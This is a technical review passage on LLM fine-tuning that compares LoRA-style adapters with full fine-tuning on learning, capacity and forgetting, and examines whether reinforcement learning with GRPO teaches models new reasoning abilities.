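The columns of V are independent input directions, and the columns of U are the matching output directions. Σ lists how strongly the matrix connects each pair. MiCA uses the r output directions with the weakest connections as the adapter's matrix B, which stays frozen, and trains only A. The idea is that the strongest directions carry the model's general abilities, so storing new facts in the weakest ones should do less damage.

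Rüdiger and Raschka trained Llama 2 7B on a German history book of about 100,000 tokens and tested it with 102 multiple-choice questions. The chat model scored 27.4 percent before this training, 29.4 percent after training with LoRA and 39.2 percent after training with MiCA. They report up to a 5.9-fold improvement in learning, which is the ratio of MiCA's 11.8-point gain to LoRA's 2.0-point gain. MiCA added 12 correct answers and LoRA added two. Guessing would score 25 percent, so MiCA still left most of the tested facts unlearned.

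MiCA's advantage over LoRA was smaller in a test on ten OpenAI blog posts and their paraphrases, which used 300 questions and eight runs per method. On Llama 2, LoRA raised the score from 56.2 to 58.3 percent, while MiCA raised it to 61.3 percent with about 6 percent as many trainable weights as LoRA. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 72.9 percent before training, 73.9 percent with LoRA and 75.6 percent with MiCA.

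The researchers also tested whether the weakest directions were the best choice. On Qwen, freezing B to the strongest directions gave 74.2 percent and freezing it to random ones gave 73.8, both below MiCA's 75.6. Part of the benefit may therefore come from freezing B, whichever directions are used, and choosing the weakest ones adds another point or two. All these tests measured recall of facts from the text, so a higher score doesn't show that the model could combine those facts or reverse them.

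## When does a cheap adapter fall behind full fine-tuning?

A LoRA adapter saves memory by training only a small number of added weights, and this restriction may also limit what the model learns. An adapter usually falls only slightly behind full fine-tuning with a few thousand examples, but it can fall far behind with billions of tokens of unfamiliar text.

### Twenty billion tokens of code and mathematics

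Biderman and colleagues made the most direct large-scale comparison, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained some copies on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and others on up to 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, repeating some of the pages to reach that total. In each field they compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the main weight matrices. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, which tests coding, and GSM8K, which tests school math word problems.

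| Training | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 8 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, rank 16 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| Code, rank 64 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 17.6 | 19.6 |
| Code, rank 256 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 20.8 | 22.4 |
| Code, full fine-tuning | 17.2 | 21.8 | 25.8 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, rank 16 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.8 |
| Mathematics, rank 64 | 15.0 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| Mathematics, rank 256 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 20.2 |
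| Mathematics, full fine-tuning | 16.5 | 22.4 | 23.8 | 29.3 |

On code, the best adapter needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match the score that full fine-tuning reached with four billion. On mathematics, it peaked at 20.3 percent after 16 billion tokens, while full fine-tuning reached 22.4 percent after four billion and was still improving at the end of training. The rank-16 adapter gained almost nothing over Llama 2's starting score of 14.5 percent, even after 20 billion tokens of mathematics.

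To find out why, Biderman and colleagues examined how full fine-tuning on code had changed each weight matrix. They counted the independent directions needed to account for 90 percent of the change. After only 250 million tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, and it rose with further training. In one matrix with 4,096 possible directions, the count was more than 1,500.

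An adapter of rank 16 can't reproduce a change like that, but it may not have to. Nothing in full fine-tuning favors changes that use few directions, and a simpler change might work as well. Adding small random numbers to a matrix produced a similar pattern, so a change can involve many directions without containing much useful learning.

### Worked examples

After full fine-tuning on the 73 million tokens of programming questions, Llama 2 scored 49.7 percent on HumanEval, nearly twice its best score from training on raw code. The eight passes over the questions used about 580 million training tokens in total, one thirty-fourth as many as the run on raw code.

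The main reason is probably that the worked examples closely match the test. In HumanEval, the model is given a description of a function and has to write it. Each worked example gives practice at the same task, writing a program that meets a request. A model trained on raw code spends most of its training on other things, such as continuing a half-written file or predicting variable names.

The mathematics results show the same pattern. The 103-million-token set, MetaMathQA, contains reworded problems from the training sections of GSM8K and MATH, with solutions. Full fine-tuning on it raised the GSM8K score to 64.2 percent, compared with 29.3 percent after 20 billion tokens of web pages. The model had practised on many problems like those in the test, though not on the test problems themselves. Scores like these are a poor measure of how much each data set taught the model overall. Raw code,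 for example, may add knowledge of libraries and programming styles that HumanEval's short problems hardly use.

Adapters also came much closer to full fine-tuning on these sets. On the programming questions, the rank-256 adapter scored 49.8 percent after four passes, matching the best result of full fine-tuning, while rank 64 scored 41.7 percent and rank 16 scored 35.8. On mathematics, rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning, with 62.4 percent. Biderman and colleagues suggest that English word problems are closer to Llama 2's pretraining data than code is, so fine-tuning had to change the model less.

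They found an even smaller difference on Tülu-v2-mix, a general collection of about 326,000 conversations, science questions and other tasks. Even the rank-16 adapter matched full fine-tuning in conversation when GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions. It did somewhat worse on GSM8K, with a best score of 28.0 percent against 32.4 for full fine-tuning.

### When an adapter is large enough

Thinking Machines looked for the conditions under which an adapter matches full fine-tuning. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass over two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of worked reasoning, with adapter ranks from 1 to 512. It measured loss instead of test scores and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for every setting.

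With full fine-tuning, loss fell by about the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled. High-rank adapters followed almost the same curve. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind soonest. They still improved, but each further example helped them less than it helped a fully fine-tuned model. Running out of capacity seems to slow learning rather than stop it at a fixed point.

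An adapter's position matters as well as its size. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (often called the MLP), which processes each token separately and contains most of the weights. Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA, recommended adapting only the attention part. Thinking Machines found that this worked clearly worse than adapting only the feed-forward part, and that adapting both was no better than adapting the feed-forward part alone. Parameter count does not explain the difference, since a feed-forward adapter with 0.24 billion parameters did better than an attention adapter with 0.25 billion. Biderman and colleagues saw a similar pattern on programming questions.

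Large batches can also hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning. The batch size is the number of examples the trainer processes before each change to the weights. On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning widened as the batches grew, and a higher rank did not narrow it. Thinking Machines suspects the cause is that an adapter changes the model through the product of two matrices, which is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so a trainer can usually avoid this problem by using them.

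In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained adapters for Llama 2 7B on 100,000 mathematics examples and found that accuracy varied by more than 10 percent across batch sizes, even with the best learning rate for each. They also dispute the rule that smaller batches are always better, since very small ones brought no further gain. Larger data sets tolerated larger batches, while rank made little difference.

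Batch size and learning rate can make one method look better than another. PiSSA and MiLoRA are modified forms of LoRA. PiSSA starts with the strongest directions of a weight matrix and MiLoRA with the weakest. Gains had been reported for both on what seemed to be the same tests. Lee and Lee found that PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, matching the batch sizes used in each method's original tests. Ordinary LoRA, properly tuned, beat both on mathematics. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) likewise reports that different versions of LoRA reach similar scores once each has a suitable learning rate. Small advantages for any new version, such as MiCA's, therefore need careful checking.

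A larger set of experiments supports Thinking Machines' main result, with a small correction. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on data from four business customers. Each run made one pass over 5,000 examples, and the adapters had rank 64. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the adapters typically achieved 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model.

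Full fine-tuning had a consistent but very small advantage. The data were unusually clean, because a model had revised each answer until it passed the customer's quality check. In a separate test with two of the models, rank 32 was almost as good as rank 64, and higher ranks added little.

### Measuring capacity in bits

An adapter's capacity is hard to measure with ordinary text, because a model can predict much of a sentence it has never seen. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) instead trained on random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorizing them.

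Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 possibilities. One such token contains log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so the whole sequence contains 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode the sequence using the model's predictions, the same kind of code that Alice sends to Bob in the definition of excess description length. They then calculated

memorized bits = 704 − bits needed after training

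and counted zero if the result was negative. A model that needs only 100 bits for a sequence has memorized 604. Tan and colleagues added up the memorized bits for all the sequences and used more and more sequences until the total levelled off. They took the largest total as the capacity and divided it by the number of trainable parameters. The table shows the results for a model with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 training steps.

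| Weights trained | Number of parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2,215,488 | 3.95 |
| Rank 16, all matrices | 196,608 | 3.40 |
| Rank 5, feed-forward only | 38,400 | 3.06 |
| Rank 3, all matrices | 36,864 | 2.99 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 12,288 | 2.39 |
| Rank 8, attention only | 36,864 | 2.03 |

Adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter, less than full fine-tuning. The feed-forward adapter stored about 50% more per parameter than the attention adapter, and more than four times as much on the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B. The advantage of adapting the feed-forward part therefore extends to meaningless text.

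These rates give a rough estimate of how much an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B can store. A rank-16 adapter has about 44 million parameters. It can store about 150 million bits (19 megabytes) at 3.4 bits per parameter, or about 11 megabytes at 2 bits. All 8 billion of the model's weights can store about 4 gigabytes at 3.95 bits each. The next table compares these capacities with several amounts of text, using the rule of thumb of one bit per token.

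| Text or weights | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 12 kilobytes |
| 73 million tokens (the programming questions) | 9 megabytes |
| Rank-16 adapter | 11–19 megabytes |
| Rank-256 adapter | 175–300 megabytes |
| 20 billion tokens | 2.5 gigabytes |
| All the weights of Llama 3.1 8B | 4 gigabytes |

The storage rates come from models far smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. The model in the first table has about 1/3,600 as many parameters, and the largest that Tan and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion. Rank-1 adapters on the Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and those figures were still rising when training ended. Nineteen megabytes is therefore an estimate based on the highest rate measured, and a better training method might store more. A typical small run would store much less because it is far shorter. The figures for the model in the first table were 14 to 34 percent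 lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000.

A text also contains less new information than its size suggests. Memorizing it word for word, including every arbitrary choice of phrase, takes one bit per token, but a model that learns a skill can ignore most of that detail. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 additions of three-digit numbers. The model's accuracy rose from 77 percent to about 95 percent, but the adapter stored only about 190 bits specific to those examples.

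Facts that the model can't work out take up more of the adapter's space. The researchers also hid random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in another training set. After three passes, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the set and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. The adapter had plenty of room for all the numbers, so the shortfall came from too little repetition.

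### Reconciling the results

The capacity estimates explain much of the apparent conflict between Biderman et al. and Thinking Machines. Twenty billion tokens contain roughly ten times as many bits as a rank-256 adapter can hold, while the programming and mathematics questions fit easily. Both studies found that on instruction sets, high-rank adapters match or nearly match full fine-tuning and low-rank ones fall behind. Thinking Machines also accepts that adapters do worse when training resembles pretraining.

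But limited capacity can't be the whole explanation. On raw code, the rank-256 adapter was already three points behind full fine-tuning after one billion tokens, which should not have been enough to fill it. The rank-16 adapter fell behind on the programming questions during the first pass, although it could in principle have held all 73 million tokens.

The learning rate may explain part of the gap. Thinking Machines found that adapters did best with about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and O'Neill and colleagues found a typical ratio of 33. Biderman and colleagues used the same rate for both methods on the 20 billion tokens of code, and four times the rate for adapters on mathematics. They report a thorough search for the best rates, but they plot its results only for the question sets, where adapters did need about ten times the rate.

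A learning rate that is too low could also look like a shortage of capacity. Biderman and colleagues set α to twice the rank, which kept the factor α/r in the LoRA formula at 2. According to Thinking Machines' analysis of early training, this makes high-rank adapters change the model more at each step than low-rank ones do. A low learning rate would therefore have held back the low ranks most. Repeating the 20-billion-token runs at higher learning rates would show how much of the gap remains. Some of it probably would, because the text contains far more than the adapters can hold.

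Researchers disagree about the best value of α. Biderman and colleagues found that a rank-256 adapter did much better with an α of 512 than with 32 at every learning rate they tried. But O'Neill and colleagues found 32 best in every case, and Thinking Machines couldn't improve on it.

Newer experiments show that an adapter can sometimes match full fine-tuning even on billions of tokens. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained open models on 6 billion tokens from web pages collected after the models' original training data, then tested them on recent news. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, full training raised the score from 0.484 to 0.540 out of 1. A rank-128 adapter reached 0.525 and a rank-256 adapter 0.534. Repeating the full training run changed its score by 0.015, so the gaps between the adapters and full training may be chance.

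Six billion tokens contain about ten times as many bits as the rank-128 adapter can store, but much of the text was probably not new to the model. Between 60 and 70 percent of the web addresses had appeared in earlier collections, and in the two models whose progress the researchers tracked, scores levelled off in the first third of training. The adapter had to learn only what had changed, but it would have to learn more if the text were unfamiliar code or mathematics.

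Öncel and colleagues also saw no speedup from using an adapter, and Biderman and colleagues found that adapters tended to train more slowly with standard software. The calculated one-third saving in compute may therefore not shorten a training run.

An adapter can also fall behind when there is very little training data. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on conversations that follow a set procedure, 2,700 about insurance claims and 6,264 about support for the video-calling service Zoom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 200 new conversations from each model. On insurance, full fine-tuning beat the rank-32 adapter by an average of 2.17 points and the rank-128 adapter by 1.93. On Zoom support, it beat them by 0.90 and 0.84 points, respectively.

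Insufficient capacity is an unlikely cause here, since four times as many parameters closed so little of the gap. Following a procedure may require changes in many directions at once, as the paper's title suggests, or the adapters may have needed different training settings. O'Neill and colleagues found almost no gap with about as many examples, but they compared the methods by loss. One wrong step can ruin a conversation while affecting only a few of its tokens, so a small difference in average loss could accompany a large difference in results.

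Rank matters more when the task is to memorize documents. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) found that an adapter's rank had to roughly double each time the number of documents doubled, up to 99 documents. Higher ranks also needed a lower learning rate, and without it they performed as if they had less capacity. The study used only one run per setting, so its exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the trend fits the storage measurements.

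### What each method forgets

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of everyday reasoning and school science. The table shows that average next to the score on the skill the model was learning, both in percent.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Method | New skill | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens of code | Full | 26.3 | 54.5 |
| | Rank 256 | 22.4 | 61.7 |
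| | Rank 16 | 16.2 | 63.5 |
| 20 billion tokens of mathematics | Full | 29.3 | 61.8 |
| | Rank 256 | 20.2 | 61.6 |
| | Rank 16 | 15.8 | 63.7 |
| Programming questions, four passes | Full | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| | Rank 256 | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| | Rank 16 | 35.8 | 65.2 |

After 250 million tokens of code, the adapters still averaged about 64.5 percent on the general tests, so Llama 2 probably started near that score. From that starting point, full fine-tuning on code lowered the average by about ten points, and the rank-256 adapter lowered it by about three.

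An adapter that learns less should also forget less, so it is fairer to compare models that have gained similar new skills. After full fine-tuning on four billion tokens of code, the model scored 21.8 percent on HumanEval and 59.9 on the general tests. The rank-256 adapter scored slightly higher on both after 20 billion tokens. Its advantage was much larger on the programming questions, where it matched full fine-tuning's best HumanEval score with far less forgetting.

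The result was the opposite for mathematics. Full fine-tuning on four billion tokens beat the best adapter on GSM8K and also had a slightly higher general score, 62.9 percent against 62.0. The web pages contain a lot of ordinary English, which may have helped the model keep its general abilities. An adapter therefore helps protect those abilities when the new text is very different from ordinary language, but it isn't always the better compromise.

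On the programming questions, full fine-tuning with weight decay or dropout, two standard methods of limiting overfitting, caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning alone. When each model attempted a problem 50 times, the base model produced the most distinct programs, followed by the adapted model and then the fully fine-tuned one.

Öncel and colleagues trained models on 6 billion tokens of newer web text and found hardly any loss of general ability. Each model's average over 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of its starting value, perhaps because so much of the text resembled what the model had read before. Individual answers still changed. Across all their runs, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for every one they gained. On true-or-false questions about older events, the three models that learned most switched from right to wrong on 9 to 13 percent of the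 questions, though they gained more correct answers than they lost.

### Intruder dimensions

Two models with the same score on a new task can still differ internally. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the weight matrices of models trained by the two methods, including some of the Llama 2 models from Biderman and colleagues. It broke each matrix into independent directions ranked by strength, as MiCA does.

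After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions were nearly the same as in the base model. After training with LoRA, some of the strongest were new. The researchers call these intruder dimensions. In their definition, a direction y in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

cos(y, xᵢ) < ε for every direction xᵢ of the original matrix

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles, and the researcher chooses the cut-off ε. An intruder is therefore a strong direction that resembles none of the old ones. Intruders became rarer at very high ranks, and an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none.

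Models with more intruders had also forgotten more. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting was 0.97 across learning rates and training lengths in RoBERTa, a small, older language model, and 0.59 in the Llama 2 models. The number of intruders was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix without further training. In a Llama 2 model that had learned mathematics with a rank-256 adapter, they cut each of these to 30 percent of its strength. Accuracy on the mathematics test fell by only 0.1 percent, while the damage to the model's predictions of general text shrank by a third. Weakening an original direction of similar strength instead increased forgetting. This is good evidence that intruders do harm outside the training task and that the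 new skill barely depends on their full strength.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out when an intruder should appear. A change to a matrix has to reach a certain strength before it stands out from the directions already there. For each layer, they calculate

s* = θ / (γ × σ)

where θ is the threshold for that layer, which they calculate from the base model's weights alone. σ is the strength of the strongest direction in the adapter's product BA, and γ is the factor α/r. If s* is below 1, the adapter should create an intruder at its normal strength.

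Across 18 adapters, the formula's predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82 percent of the layers. Using each adapter's typical measured threshold for all its layers does about as well, but only the formula also predicts which layers are most at risk.

The formula explains why full fine-tuning avoids intruders. Full fine-tuning spread its changes over about 385 directions in a Qwen model and 345 in a Llama model, so even the strongest direction was 100 to 200 times too weak to cross the threshold. An adapter has to concentrate its changes in a few directions.

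The same training recipe affects base models very differently. With rank-256 adapters, it produced intruders in 91 percent of the layers of Mistral 7B, 8 to 17 percent in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and none in OLMo 2. The Mistral model's score on HellaSwag, one of the three general tests that Biderman and colleagues used, fell from 62.6 to 53.4 percent.

When Xie and Alanwar halved the learning rate, the share of Mistral layers over the threshold fell from 91 to 27 percent. Mistral's HellaSwag score recovered to 59.0 percent, and its score on the mathematics task rose slightly, from 64.6 to 68.8. The same change made almost no difference to Qwen, which had forgotten little. Raising the learning rate to help an adapter learn may therefore also make it forget more. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa, adapters trained at high learning rates forgot more than full fine-tuning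 did.

Intruders can also build up when a model learns several tasks in turn. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each adapter into the model's weights before starting the next task. Each task added intruders, and the model lost its earlier skills faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. For several small tasks, it is safer to keep a separate adapter for each and load it only when needed.

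## Does reinforcement learning teach new abilities?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers instead of text that someone else wrote. It suits problems whose answers a program can check, such as by comparing a number with the correct answer or running code against tests. It requires problems and a checker but no worked solutions, which makes it attractive on a small budget. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use old ones more reliably.

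A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. A program scores each answer, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The trainer calculates each answer's advantage, (r − m)/σ, where r is its score, m is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation of the scores.
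4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward m is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this tends to happen on the hardest problems, where a model has the most to learn.

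The method reduces the number of examples needed more than the amount of computing. With 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each, the model has to write 320,000 answers. At an average of 500 tokens each, that is 160 million tokens, more than a public instruction dataset contains. By the rule of six, training an 8-billion-parameter model on them would take about five hours on an H100 and cost $16, not counting the time needed to write the answers.

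### One bit per answer

Thinking Machines argues that reinforcement learning needs very little room in a model. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of a worked answer can carry information. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens and get back a single score, and a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit. Thinking Machines used about 10,000 problems from MATH with 32 answers each, so the scores supplied at most

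10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

or 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten for every bit. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on 5.3 million scored answers, and Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce even that result.

Its experiments support the argument. On MATH and GSM8K, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak scores as full fine-tuning, within the noise. On DeepMath, a larger and generally harder collection, Qwen3-8B improved at almost the same rate with adapters of different ranks as with full fine-tuning. With both methods, the model began to backtrack and check its own work.

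Even a rank-1 adapter may be larger than necessary. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91 percent on GSM8K while training only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Such a small change suggests that the model already had nearly all of the ability, as in the experiment with 100 randomly chosen parameters. Qwen's developers had included pretraining data that improves performance in mathematics, which is why Thinking Machines used Llama for its first tests.

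Even so few bits could be enough to teach a new ability. Suppose a model can carry out 1,000 different steps, and a certain kind of problem needs three of them in the right order. There are a billion possible sequences, so picking out the right one takes about 30 bits. In principle, 320,000 bits could pick out more than 10,000 such sequences. A model could therefore learn new combinations of known steps from the scores, even though the limit rules out learning a large body of facts from them.

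### Secrets the model never guesses

A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, so it has to guess it before a grader can reward it. Tan and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the same rank-4 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. Most of the 2,000 training prompts contained a personnel record and asked for one field from it. They also mixed in questions about secret codes, such as a certain user's code, and the answers to these questions appeared only as training targets.

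Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the information in the two-digit codes and 60 percent of the information in the eight-digit codes. GRPO stored none in either case. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model made 1,536 attempts over three passes, and at most 10 were right. The codes it guessed more often became slightly more likely, so longer training might have taught it some of them. There are about 90 million possible eight-digit codes, and the model never guessed one correctly.

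GRPO did store some information about answers that the model could already produce. On the three-digit additions, it reached about the same accuracy as supervised fine-tuning but stored less than a third as much information specific to its training examples, about 57 bits. Rewarding an answer makes all of its tokens more likely, so the one-bit limit applies only to what the grader adds, not to everything the adapter records. These results come from one small model and two artificial tasks, but the reason for them is general, so reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach names, dates or codes.

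### Given enough tries

A model may be able to reach a new skill by combining steps it already knows, so the planted secrets don't settle whether reinforcement learning can teach skills. The main dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which measured how many problems a model can solve if it has many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

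pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 1 percent and its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 92 percent. The pass@k of a whole test is the average over its problems.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 difficult math problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

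| Problems | Attempts | Base model | After 150 steps | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, used in training | 1 | 9.9 | 26.1 | 42.5 |
| | 256 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| Omni-MATH, new | 1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 28.3 |
| | 256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 63.9 |
| MATH500 | 1 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 76.3 |
| | 256 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

The trained model solved nearly three times as many new Omni-MATH problems as the base model when each had one attempt per problem, but the base model solved more when each had 256. The same pattern appeared in other models, and in programming and visual reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems. Its base model solved the same 19 and four others.

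A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one with correct reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a correct program. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, without adding new ones. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

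*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on easier problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B always chose its most probable token, there were 29 GSM8K questions it answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. With 64 random attempts, the base model solved all 29. Short training mostly taught a related model to present answers in the form the grader expected, but a further 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent even when the researchers ignored format. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also attributes the gains to changes in the model's final output probabilities rather than to changes in how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

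Pass@k has a weakness as a measure of ability. Given enough attempts, a program that typed at random would solve everything, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. For that reason they used between 128 and 1,024 attempts, but no particular number separates problems a model can solve from problems it can't. A solution that turns up once in 256 attempts is also of little use to someone who can't check the answers. Whether or not we call it teaching, raising that solution's probability to 80 percent makes a large practical difference.

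### Rechecking the comparison

The evidence that training makes models solve fewer problems is weaker than it looks in the graphs. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Yang counted a crossover only if the trained model was significantly ahead of its base model at some number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger number. Only one model met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for the number of comparisons.

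The maximum answer length made a large difference to how the base and trained models compared. Graders count unfinished answers as wrong, and base models tend to write longer answers. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model failed to finish 30.6 percent of its answers, compared with 12.2 percent for its trained version, DeepScaleR-1.5B, and the trained version never fell behind the base model. At 32,000 tokens, few answers were cut off, and the trained version did fall behind.

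Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems at the longer limit. The two with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model once allowed somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts per problem, while the two with 7 billion showed no clear loss. On most of the hard problems, which the base model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, the smaller models typically succeeded two to seven times as often. But on 2 to 3 percent of the problems the base model could solve, they settled on one wrong answer and never solved the problem.

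The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. Training raised the number of successful attempts to 105 on one problem and lowered it to zero on the other. Pass@k can therefore fall even when the model has improved on some problems. But improvement on problems the base model sometimes solved is still not a new ability.

In Yang's training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, four versions of GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout. These results support the view that ordinary reinforcement learning adds little on familiar mathematics and that worked solutions can add more.

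### Problems the base model never solves

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL (2025). Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for an unusually long time. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL expanded the range of problems the model could solve on tasks where its base did poorly, namely two-dimensional letter puzzles. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes expansion on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar tasks, and plateaus on others. ProRL's model was one of the two that fell behind in Yang's test on competition mathematics. Longer training seems to have helped mainly where the base model was weak.

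Sun and colleagues looked for a clearer case by turning Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the colours on their tapes, into a programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the problems in one family, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training did not improve the model, because every answer in a group failed.

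The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This alone produced almost no complete solutions, but it gave the model a starting point. When they switched back to pass-or-fail scores, the model solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems for about 450 steps, then improved suddenly to nearly 100 percent. In a second set of tasks, the trained models also handled harder and recombined versions of familiar problems, but did poorly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

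In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled all of a small model's pretraining, so they could see exactly what it had learned. They taught it rules for replacing strings of letters, then asked it to reduce long strings to a single letter. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". Full solutions to the harder problems had too many steps to fit within the 256-token limit.

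On the two hardest levels, the base model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts. It learned to merge steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused these shortcuts on new problems. With supervised training on its own successful answers, the model improved faster at first and then levelled off. This training taught it to copy every step of a successful answer, including invalid ones, while with GRPO it also learned from failed answers.

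The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any problems at four levels of difficulty beyond the length limit, even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It also used one shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and that training had never required.

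This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach procedures that the base model almost never produces. But the length limit exaggerates the result. With a longer limit, the base model might have solved many of the same problems step by step, so it lacked the shortcuts more than the underlying knowledge.

### Conditions for a new ability

Whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities depends heavily on how hard the training problems are. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports experiments on small models pretrained from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems within that range, reinforcement learning raised the share the models solved in a single attempt, but not the share they solved at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128). When the reinforcement learning problems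 had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, pass@128 rose on problems harder than any in pretraining. Training on problems far too hard for the base model did not produce the same gains.

The models also had to have seen simple examples of a new kind of story in pretraining before reinforcement learning could extend their skills to problems that used it. This worked when those examples made up at least about 1 percent of pretraining, and failed when they made up 0.1 percent or none.

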